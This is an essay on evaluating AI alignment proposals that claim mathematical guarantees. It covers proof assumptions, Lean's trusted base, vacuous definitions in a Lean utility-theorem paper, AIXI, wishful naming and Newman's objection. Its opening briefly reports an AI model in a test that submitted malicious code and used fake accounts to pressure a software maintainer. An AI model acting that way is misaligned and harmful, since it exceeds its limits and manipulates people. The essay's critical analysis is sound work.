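# How to judge alignment proposals that promise mathematical guarantees from new formalisms

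## What does a mathematical guarantee of alignment consist of?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines AI alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits that people set for it. The definition comes from AISI's inquiry into one of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, during which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Developers mostly work on alignment by experiment. They train a model on human ratings or written principles, test how it behaves, and train it again where it falls short. A model that passes these tests may still behave differently in a situation that nobody tried.

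Some authors therefore look for a proof. They describe an AI system in a formalism, which is a set of mathematical objects and rules such as a geometry, an algebra or a logic, and derive a theorem about how the system behaves. A guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property", which its author offers as grounds for trust. Academic theorists study formal games between people and machines. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the UK research agency ARIA, suggests combining scientific models of the world with proofs. The manifesto *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. Some people writing on online forums derive ethics from physics, or good conduct from the geometry of a space of values.

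Every mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions. In 1979, for example, the computer scientist Michael Rabin proved that any attacker who could decrypt messages in his cipher could also factor a certain large number, that is, split it into the primes that multiply to give it. Cryptographers came to call such ciphers "provably secure". But *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) points out that nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Rabin's theorem therefore establishes security only if we assume that it is.

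Guarantees of alignment depend on assumptions. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that the formal results rely on the judge verifying the arguments correctly and without bias. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine cooperate in a game, and the machine has to learn the person's goal as they play. The theory assumes that both players start with the same probabilities for everything they are unsure of.

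The theorem is also about a model. A debate theorem, for example, represents the judge as a mathematical object, whereas a real judge is a person with limited attention. Showing that a proved property also holds in the real system, which is called transfer, requires a separate argument, much of it empirical. For this reason, the essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* distinguishes guarantees from estimates. An engineer might estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen one time in a hundred. A guarantee that it will never do so is a much stronger claim, and predictions about real-world systems have normally been treated as estimates.

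### Specifications and proof assistants

To prove that a system has a property, someone must first write the property down as a specification in a formal language. A specification differs from a program, which sets out how to do the job. In the milk-delivery example from *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), the specification requires one delivery at each store over the shortest total distance, and the program is the list of blocks and turns.

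Smith also shows how a proof can succeed while the program fails. Suppose the specification for a factoring program requires it, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. The proof contains no error, since 1 × 14 is 14. The programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. Even after that is fixed, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith concludes that a "proof of correctness" establishes only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. He still thinks such proofs are useful, because attempting them forces designers to spell out the model on which both descriptions rest, and designers find many bugs in the process.

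A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A person or an AI system may find a proof by any method. Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users therefore need not trust the software that searched for the proof. They still have to trust the proof's trusted base, which consists of the axioms and definitions, the checker, and the hardware and operating system the checker runs on. If the proof is about a program that someone then compiles and runs, the trusted base also includes the compiler.

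The trusted base can fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Even with such bugs fixed, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* acknowledges.

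### The five links

The argument from "somebody has proved it" to "the deployed system has good values" has five steps, and it fails if any step fails. MIRI and Smith recount older cases from computing that illustrate how each step can fail.

1. The proof is correct. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme easily, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

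2. The formal statement means what the surrounding prose means. The factoring program breaks here. The programmer wanted proper factors, and the formal statement allowed 1 and 14.

3. The symbols refer to the intended things. The rule that says which thing in the world each formal symbol stands for is the interpretation, and it lies outside the proof. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. What the system treated as a missile was in fact a pattern of radar echoes, and Smith sees no reason to think that a correctness proof would have brought the problem to light.

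4. Real agents and real people meet the assumptions, closely enough to survive optimisation. Soon after Rabin published his proof, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing would find the whole system much easier to break. Attackers search for whatever the assumptions leave out. An optimiser that compares a great many actions in pursuit of a high score can end up in the same gaps, with no attacker involved.

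5. The built system matches the modelled one. A physical computer draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation while it runs a cipher, and statistical analysis of either can sometimes be enough to break the cipher. Security proofs usually leave both out.

### A toy example

A guarantee can have all five links and still be provable in two sentences. Let A be a finite list of actions available to an agent, and let V be a function that assigns each action a numerical value.

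- Definition: an agent is aligned if the action a* that it takes satisfies V(a*) ≥ V(a) for every action a in A.
- Construction: the agent computes V(a) for every a in A and takes an action with the highest result.
- Theorem: the agent is aligned.
- Proof: a finite list of numbers has a largest member. The agent takes an action with that value, so no action in A has a higher one.

The proof is correct and would take a few lines in Lean. The author claims in prose that the agent has good values, but proves only that the agent's action scores at least as high on V as any other. The only link between the two claims is the author's definition of "aligned". If we replace that word with a neutral term such as "V-maximal", the theorem becomes "an agent that maximises V is V-maximal".

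Suppose an agent runs a power plant and can repair a fault, report it or hide it, and V assigns these actions the values 3, 2 and 1. The agent repairs the fault. If we replace V with −V, the same construction yields an agent that hides the fault, and the same proof certifies that agent as aligned. The proof uses only the fact that V gives each action a number, so it works for every V and cannot distinguish a good one from a bad one.

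The problem is worse if the author may pick V after watching the agent, because the claim "this agent is aligned with some V" is then true of any agent. For any action, there is a V that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to everything else, and an agent that takes the action maximises that V. Großmann (2026) makes a parallel point about intentions in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that almost any harmful result can later pass as "unintended" unless someone fixes the relevant intention independently of the outcome.

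So the important question is what V is. The author may say that V stands for human well-being, but that is an interpretation, not part of the theorem. The numbers must come from some source, perhaps surveys or clicks of approval, and the agent maximises them whatever they are called. They are a proxy, a formal goal that stands in for what people want and may differ from it. Großmann divides the search for a suitable target into a normative problem (what the target should be, given that people's values conflict), an epistemic problem (what people actually want, and what consequences actions will have) and a dynamic problem (the target changes over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves). The toy theorem solves none of these problems, and adding difficult geometry between the definition and the conclusion would not change that unless the geometry helped determine which V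 is right.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare every available action and score each one correctly. An assistant that writes replies of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible replies, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, which is too many for any machine to compare. The scores will also contain errors. Suppose the agent's estimate of V is right for 999 actions out of 1,000 but rates the remaining action, a disastrous one, above all the others. An agent that chooses at random takes the disastrous action once in a thousand times, but the agent in the theorem takes it every time because it always picks the action with the highest score. An estimate that is accurate on average can therefore be useless to a maximiser, so the assumptions have to hold closely enough that the highest-scoring action is still a good one.

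A guarantee must also cover the machine itself. Today's language models contain no code that computes V for every action and takes the action with the highest value. Developers adjust a network's weights until it does well on a finite set of examples, then rely on it to behave similarly elsewhere. But it may not. Großmann cites cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Proving that a particular trained network maximises any stated function in every situation it might meet would be a considerable achievement, but V would still need an interpretation.

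MIRI, whose staff pursued formal work on AI for years, made a similar distinction in a 2013 article. It argued that nobody can be fully certain that a formal specification of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, and that this specification seems much harder to write than one for security because it involves a lot of philosophy. MIRI still valued proofs because it thought they offered more precision than any other method, and it recommended using them alongside testing.

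### Why the question matters more in late 2026

A difficult proof used to be indirect evidence that the other links were sound, because the few people who could produce one had usually worked with the formalism for years, long enough to notice an odd definition or an assumption that nothing satisfies. AI systems have weakened that inference. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experienced formalisers, write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, and that Anthropic's Claude formally verified Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Around 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a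 subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

Someone with an alignment proposal can use the same tools. They can ask a model to formalise the proposal and prove its main theorem, and the proof may well be correct, particularly if the definitions leave as little to prove as those in the toy example. But the proof doesn't establish what V stands for or whether any real agent maximises it. A human reader must also check that the formal statement matches the prose. In a notice on *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalised research, Google DeepMind says that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs but that people must still verify that the formal statements are faithful to the papers.

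When models can produce proofs easily, a reader who doubts a guarantee can also ask a model to replace V with −V and prove the theorem again. If the proof still works without changes, it never depended on V being good.

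## Is the theorem true, and does it say what its author says it says?

An error in a published proof can go unnoticed for years while thousands of people use the result. Adam is an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and it and its variants have trained many large language models. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014 along with a convergence proof. The proof concerns a simple class of problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks a point and then learns the penalty for that choice. It was meant to show that Adam's average penalty approaches that of the best fixed point. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) found an error in the proof and constructed a problem where Adam's average penalty does not approach that of the best fixed point.

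Adam keeps a running average of recent squared gradients (a gradient measures how steeply the loss rises) and divides each step by the square root of that average. The proof relies on the resulting step size never growing. That holds for some older algorithms, but in Adam, a large gradient's effect on the average gradually fades, and as the average shrinks, the step size grows again.

In the counterexample, Adam chooses a number x between −1 and 1. The cost is Cx in every third round, with C greater than 2, and −x in the other rounds. If C is 3, the costs over three rounds add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set Adam's running average of squared gradients to give little weight to old gradients. When the gradient is 3, the average jumps, and Adam moves only about 1.05 times its learning rate towards −1. Over the next two rounds the average falls, and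 Adam moves about 0.76 and 0.97 times its learning rate towards +1. The net movement over every three rounds is therefore towards +1, and Adam ends up there, at the worst available point.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant that stores the largest average so far, which restores the property the proof needs. Most engineers kept using Adam because it works well on the networks they train. That success was not evidence for the theorem, which made a claim about every problem in a different class.

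AI systems make such errors too. OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code, and Lean's kernel catches mistakes of this kind.

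### What Lean leaves to the reader

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the one in the paper, so the reader has to compare the two. Xena gives the example of someone trying to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

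Anyone who tried to prove this statement would notice the mistake, since no proof will compile. The opposite mistake, a formal statement weaker than the intended one, is harder to notice because the proof becomes easier and Lean accepts it.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had posted the code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it stated their main theorems. In December 2026, OpenAI also posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional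 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a public build record shows Lean accepting a proof of one such counterexample, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

A statement's meaning also depends on every definition it uses. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of them contain the relevant definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups (the exceptional cases in the classification), and calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

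That reasoning works because mathematicians already knew the classification. A slip in one of the definitions would probably have made the statement false and the proof impossible. If someone defines "safe" too weakly, the theorem "this agent is safe" becomes easier to prove, and alignment has no comparable body of known results that could expose the error.

Two further gaps are easier to find. A Lean user can write `axiom` before any statement to make Lean treat it as true, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with a warning about the `sorry`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof depends on, and unfinished steps appear as `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Lean's package directory gives these three as the permitted axioms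 in an example configuration for a checking tool called comparator.

Additional axioms can be legitimate, and Rute (2025), advising amateurs on the Lean community's forum, would not rule them out completely. His more basic advice was to make sure that the code compiles, because many of the proofs that cranks and AI systems produced at the time did not. Compiling can take a lot of memory. The Xena post describes running out of it on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its author told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

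Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. `#print axioms` exposes the two files that rely on an added axiom or a placeholder, and re-running the proof through a separate checker exposes one that skips the kernel. The other three deceptive files pass every automated check, including one by a second kernel written independently in Rust. Their trick is in the definitions, so only a person who reads those will notice it. Comparator partly solves this problem. According to Lean's documentation, the reader writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. But the reader must then write the statement correctly.

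### A utility theorem offered as a foundation for alignment

A 2025 paper formalises a famous theorem of decision theory in Lean and presents the result as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, reward specification, and safe exploration". It is a good test case because its definitions are short enough to check by hand. The checks below apply to the definitions printed in the paper. Those in its public code repository may have changed since, so readers should repeat the checks on the current files.

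The theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome on a finite list. The theorem assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, it finds p at least as good as r.
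- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a chance of p (with r otherwise) to the same chance of q (with r otherwise).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixtures of p and r are better than q and some are worse.

It follows that there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point.

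The theorem is true, but it is about consistency. If an agent with utility function u satisfies the four conditions, so does an agent with utility function −u. Any content about alignment must therefore come from what the paper adds. The paper defines a structure, `AlignedAIPreferences`, that combines preferences satisfying the axioms with a safety condition, a deference condition and a utility function. In the code, `pref p q` means the AI finds p at least as good as q.

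**The safety condition.** For every lottery p and every outcome x, the paper requires the following:

`isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p`

In other words, if p gives a catastrophic outcome any chance of occurring, there must be a lottery q that the AI finds at least as good as p. The paper's appendix describes q as "some other lottery" that the AI prefers, but the formal condition does not require q to differ from p or to be strictly better, so we can take q = p. By completeness, the AI finds p at least as good as itself, so the condition holds for every lottery and every AI. Even an AI that ranks human extinction above all other outcomes satisfies it. A condition that excludes nothing is called vacuous, as is a theorem that is true only because it applies to nothing.

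An obvious repair is to require that q be strictly better than p. This excludes an AI whose favourite outcome is a catastrophe, but very little else. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to curing a disease, 9 to a catastrophe and 0 to doing nothing. Any lottery with some chance of catastrophe has an expected value below 10, so a certain cure is strictly better and the AI satisfies the condition. But if no cure is available, it chooses the catastrophe over doing nothing. The repaired condition still fails to protect anyone because q can be any lottery, even one the AI cannot bring about.

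**The deference condition.** The paper's appendix explains the idea sensibly. If people prefer p to every lottery to which they prefer q, then the AI should prefer p to q. The code, with the types left out, is:

`(∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q`

Here p and q are swapped in the part before the last arrow. Let p be a pandemic and q a cure, and suppose people rank the cure higher. Then anything they rank no higher than the pandemic, they also rank no higher than the cure. So the condition in parentheses holds, and the AI must rank the pandemic at least as high as the cure.

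The deference condition is completely reversed. Suppose a utility function h represents people's preferences, with values of 2 for the cure, 1 for no change and 0 for the pandemic. An AI that maximises −h satisfies the condition, while an AI that maximises h violates it. Reading `humanPrefs p r` as "people prefer r to p" would correct this, but that reading contradicts the appendix and the meaning of `pref`.

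Swapping the two letters would make the condition much stronger. If people have a utility function h, the only AIs that would satisfy it are those that share h, apart from its scale and zero point, and those that are indifferent between all outcomes. But because `humanPrefs` is a field of the structure, whoever constructs an "aligned" AI would still specify what people want. They could enter the AI's own preferences, and any AI would then count as deferring perfectly to people.

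**The continuity axiom.** The paper's version of continuity starts from weaker premises than the standard one. The agent must find p at least as good as q, find q at least as good as r, and strictly prefer p to r. There must then be numbers a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

a·p + (1 − a)·r is strictly better than q, and q is strictly better than b·p + (1 − b)·r.

The premises allow q = p. Suppose u(p) = 1 and u(r) = 0. The mixture of p and r with weight a on p has expected value a, and it must be strictly better than p, which has value 1. So a must be both greater than 1 and less than 1.

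The problem does not depend on those numbers, or even on the existence of a utility function. It follows from independence:

1. Suppose that an agent strictly prefers some lottery p to some lottery r.
2. Take any a strictly between 0 and 1, and mix each of the two lotteries with p, giving p the weight a. By independence, (1 − a)·p + a·p is strictly better than (1 − a)·r + a·p. The left-hand side is just p. So p is strictly better than every such mixture of p and r.
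3. By the paper's continuity axiom with q = p, at least one of those mixtures is strictly better than p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the agent in step 1 cannot exist.

An agent that satisfies the paper's axioms is therefore indifferent between all lotteries. Such an agent does satisfy the axioms, because the premises of continuity never hold for it. So the axioms are consistent, and no contradiction can be derived from them in Lean. Step 2 is half of the paper's own Claim 5.1, so the paper contains everything this derivation needs.

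The formalised utility theorem thus applies only to agents that don't care what happens, and it correctly proves that a constant utility function describes them. Likewise, only an indifferent AI satisfies `AlignedAIPreferences`. It meets the safety condition with q = p, meets the deference condition because it finds everything at least as good as everything else, and has a constant utility function. The definition therefore counts an AI as aligned only if it finds a guaranteed catastrophe just as good as any other outcome.

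The paper's own experiments could have exposed this. The paper reports that these "computational experiments" checked preferences based on a utility function against all the axioms, but the accompanying listing proves only independence. Trying to prove continuity would have failed for any agent that values two outcomes differently.

The standard axiom, which applies only when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r, solves the problem. Some of the proofs would then need changes. For example, the paper's proof of Claim 5.5, which finds a mixture of p and r exactly as good as q, applies continuity even when q is tied with p or r. A corrected proof would treat those ties separately, which is easy because a weight of 1 or 0 on p gives the required mixture. If someone made the safety condition strict before repairing continuity, no AI could satisfy the definition in any world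 with a catastrophic outcome, since every AI that met the axioms would still be indifferent. Every theorem about "aligned" AIs in such a world, including the theorem that they are all harmless, would then be true only because there are no such AIs.

In a section on reward learning, the paper claims to prove that when a model learns a utility function from people's comparisons, the learned preferences are complete and transitive under certain conditions. But the code declares this result with the keyword `axiom`, and the paper acknowledges in the appendix that it is assumed without proof. The conditions are also weaker than their names suggest. A data set has sufficient "coverage" if it contains at least one comparison. It is "consistent" if no pair appears in both directions, so a cycle in which p beats q, q beats r and r beats p counts as consistent.

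As printed, this axiom is false. A reward model in the code has a utility function and a preference relation. By default, Lean computes the relation from the function, but users can override this. We can take a data set with a single comparison, p over q, and a model whose preference relation contains only that comparison. All the axiom's conditions hold, so it implies that the relation is complete. But a complete relation must rank q as at least as good as itself, and this one doesn't. The axiom therefore leads to a contradiction, from which we can prove any statement in Lean, true or false.

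If the code had defined the preference relation by comparing utilities, the result would need no axiom. Of any two numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other, and that ordering is transitive, so completeness and transitivity would follow in a few lines for any utility function, however the model had learned it. The proof would not use the conditions on the data.

`vnm_utility_construction`, which is supposed to construct a utility function from preferences, returns 0 for every outcome and is labelled a placeholder in a comment. A later example applies it to preferences about shares. A comment there lists outputs such as 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the code as printed could only return 0, and the line that would run it is commented out. 0 happens to be a correct answer, because the example's preference function returns "true" for every comparison and so describes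 another agent that is indifferent to everything.

The section on safe exploration has a related weakness. Its structure for a safe policy includes a field called `safety_guarantee`, a proof that the policy takes only actions whose safety value reaches some threshold. Whoever constructs the policy supplies the proof, the safety values and the threshold. If every action has a safety value of 1 and the threshold is 0, every policy counts as safe. The prose also mentions formally verified bounds on regret (how much worse a policy does than the best one), but the accompanying listing does not define regret.

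### Pareto optimality and AIXI

A vacuous theorem can also come from experts who make no mistakes in their definitions. Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. (A policy is a rule that picks an action for each possible history.)

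*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. Consider a policy that always does nothing, and suppose a second policy dominates it. The second policy must do better in some environment, so there must be a history after which the two first act differently. Suppose the second policy presses a button at that point. Now consider an environment that produces exactly that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent did nothing and no reward if it pressed the button. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class. The idle policy does better in it, so the second policy does not dominate.

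The argument works for any policy, not just the idle one, including a policy that always takes the worst action in our actual environment. Hutter's original theorem remains correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Pareto optimality is informative for some classes of environments. If the class contained only one environment, the Pareto optimal policies would be exactly the best ones. The larger class used here makes the theorem look more general, but it also makes every policy Pareto optimal, because for each policy the class contains an environment that rewards that policy and punishes its rivals.

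AIXI's weighting of environments depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter showed that some languages give enough weight to environments that punish any departure from a particular policy to make AIXI stick to it. AIXI does so for as long as it expects a small amount of reward from the policy, even if the policy is to do almost nothing. It still maximises expected reward by its own weighting, so this kind of optimality implies little when the weighting is bad.

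### Three tests for vacuity

These cases suggest tests that a reader can apply to any guarantee without being able to follow the whole proof.

**One test is to substitute a bad agent.** The reader describes the worst agent the formalism can express and tries to prove that it has the guaranteed property. For AIXI, this agent is the policy that does nothing. For the utility paper's safety and deference conditions, it is the AI that maximises −h. The reader should choose the bad agent from the prose, which indicates what the property is supposed to exclude, and should fix in advance everything the author could otherwise adjust, such as the human preferences or the safety values.

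The theorem may still be useful if a bad agent satisfies its conditions. Agents with terrible goals can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but this is an objection only when an author presents the axioms as evidence of good values, because the theorem itself is about consistent choice.

**One check is to find a non-trivial example**, meaning something that satisfies all the assumptions at once and for which the conclusion could have been false. Showing that the assumptions are consistent isn't enough, because in the utility paper the indifferent agent would pass that test. The example must also have the feature that makes the theorem interesting, which here is at least one strict preference. The smallest candidate is an agent with two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, and trying it immediately reveals the problem with the continuity axiom.

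We should also look for something that lacks the guaranteed property. For Pareto optimality, this means a policy that some other policy dominates. Nobody can find one in Hutter's class, which is a reason to suspect that the property excludes nothing. An author who has worked with a formalism for some time should be able to give an example that has the property and one that lacks it. If a proposal contains general theorems but no worked example, the reader should ask for one before studying the proofs.

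In Lean, a reader can run `#print axioms` on the main theorem and look for anything beyond the three standard axioms. This would flag any theorem that used the utility paper's assumption about reward learning, but it would miss the faulty continuity condition, because the paper declares that condition as a field of a structure, not as an `axiom`. Lean therefore treats it as part of the definition of "preference relation". To catch conditions like this, a reader has to list by hand the theorem's hypotheses and the fields of every structure it mentions.

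Deleting the listed assumptions one at a time shows which ones the proof needs. If the proof still works without an assumption, the result doesn't depend on it in the way the prose suggested. This is true of the reward-learning result, which would hold without its conditions on the data once the code fixed the preference relation. A proof on paper may also rely on assumptions the author didn't list. Kingma and Ba's proof, for example, relied on a step size that never grows. In Lean, they would have had to prove that property, which is impossible for Adam, or declare it as an assumption that anyone could check against the algorithm.

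## Do the symbols labelled "values" refer to human values?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers used "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that the loop understands, which is what needed to be shown, and the name may mislead the programmer before anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding, in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed, as Paine (2009) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short appreciation that borrows the title of McDermott's paper.

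The same test works on theorems. Suppose an author describes an AI system by three quantities, Benevolence, Compassion and Greed, and designs it so that Benevolence grows at a rate of Compassion minus Greed times Benevolence. The author proves that the system's Benevolence always settles at Compassion divided by Greed, so a system with plenty of Compassion and little Greed ends up very benevolent. With neutral letters, the design is

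dx/dt = a − b·x, with a and b positive,

and the theorem states that x approaches a/b. This is true. It is equally true of a leaking tank under a running tap, if water enters at a constant rate and leaves at a rate proportional to its depth. Once the names are gone, nothing connects the theorem to ethics.

Renaming a theory's symbols doesn't refute it, though. Physicists could still use Newton's second law if it were written G1 = G2 × G3, because they know how to find forces, masses and accelerations in the world. They don't need a separate measuring procedure for each symbol either. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that nobody can define mass by measurement without also using the notion of force or of an inertial frame. A fair test is therefore whether the renamed theory, taken as a whole, has enough symbols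 tied to observable things that it could turn out to be wrong. If x were the share of stranded motorists whom a roadside robot helps, and the author had an independent way to measure a and b, the equation would be a claim about robots that is quite possibly false.

Measurements can have wishful names too. Mitchell's examples include a language test called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs beat the human scores on tests of this kind, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading, although each test covered only a narrow version of the skill it was named after. Similarly, if a proposal ties x to a score on a "Benevolence Benchmark", whether x refers to human values depends on what the benchmark measures.

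### Newman's objection: structure is too easy to find

Some authors would answer that their symbols get their meaning from structure. The formal values represent human values, they would say, because they stand in the same relations to one another as human values do. Bertrand Russell held a similar view about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that we can know the structure of the external world but not its intrinsic character. A year later, the mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied that this knowledge would amount to almost nothing. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) sets out Newman's argument with a proof.

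Suppose a formalism contains three values, honesty, kindness and comfort, and a relation "outranks": honesty outranks kindness, and both outrank comfort.

1. Take any three objects, say a spoon, a brick and a stamp.
2. Pair the spoon with honesty, the brick with kindness and the stamp with comfort.
3. Define a relation T that holds between two objects exactly when "outranks" holds between the values paired with them. The spoon then has T to the brick, and both have T to the stamp.
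4. The objects under T now have exactly the same structure as the values under "outranks".

The same steps work for any number of values, for any number of relations among them, and for distances as well as rankings. If the second collection is larger than the first, the steps can be applied to part of it. So the claim "some relation among this system's internal states has the structure of human values" is true of every system with enough internal states, including a bucket of sand, which makes it vacuous in the sense used in the previous section.

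One way out Newman considered was to count only "real" relations and exclude those, like T, that somebody makes up to fit. But to call a relation real, we must know something about it besides its structure, and Russell said we could know only structure. Specifying the objects doesn't help either. Newman imagined a group of people, some of whom are acquainted, and Votsis adds a painter who draws a line between every two acquaintances. Being acquainted and being joined by a painted line then hold between the same pairs of people, so someone who knows the people and the pattern still can't tell which relation we meant. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

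An author can fix this by defining what it means for one value to outrank another. For example, the definition could be that most of 500 surveyed adults would give up the second value before the first. The claim that a model's internal ranking matches this relation has content because it could easily be false. The survey answers of 500 people clearly don't represent all of humanity, but a critic can now discuss that weakness.

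Logicians have a formal version of McDermott's renaming. To form a theory's "Ramsey sentence", they replace each theoretical term with "there is something such that" and leave the observational terms alone. Votsis reports an argument by William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman that if a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is practically guaranteed to be true as well. Beyond those consequences, the Ramsey sentence adds only a condition on how many objects exist. The observable part of the theory remains, and *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against the common misreading that only the condition does. Similarly, in AI, the claim "there is a value function that explains this model's answers" adds hardly anything to the claim about the answers.

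Votsis thinks the charge of triviality fails. We know from arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two heaps of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the objects. Likewise, he argues, a structure that scientists reach by investigating observable relations is informative even if set theory alone could have supplied it. This seems right when someone has done the investigating, but it doesn't help an author who starts with the structure and assigns the names afterwards. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, mentions a common complaint that replies to Newman give up the spirit of structuralism. People working on alignment can give it up, because their project doesn't require that values be known by structure alone.

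### Harsanyi's theorem: when is a sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is a harder case than the earlier ones, in which nothing supported the names given to the symbols. Its symbols do start out connected to what is good for people, and the dispute is over how far that connection extends. Utilitarians hold that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more total well-being. The classical utilitarians said little about why we should add well-being up rather than combine it some other way, and Harsanyi believed his theorem filled that gap.

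Take a fixed group of people and a finite list of outcomes, and consider lotteries over those outcomes. For each person there is a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is one overall ranking. In Greaves's version, the theorem assumes three things:

- The overall ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which are the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in the previous section.
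- Each person's ranking satisfies them too.
- If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. (Economists call this a Pareto condition.)

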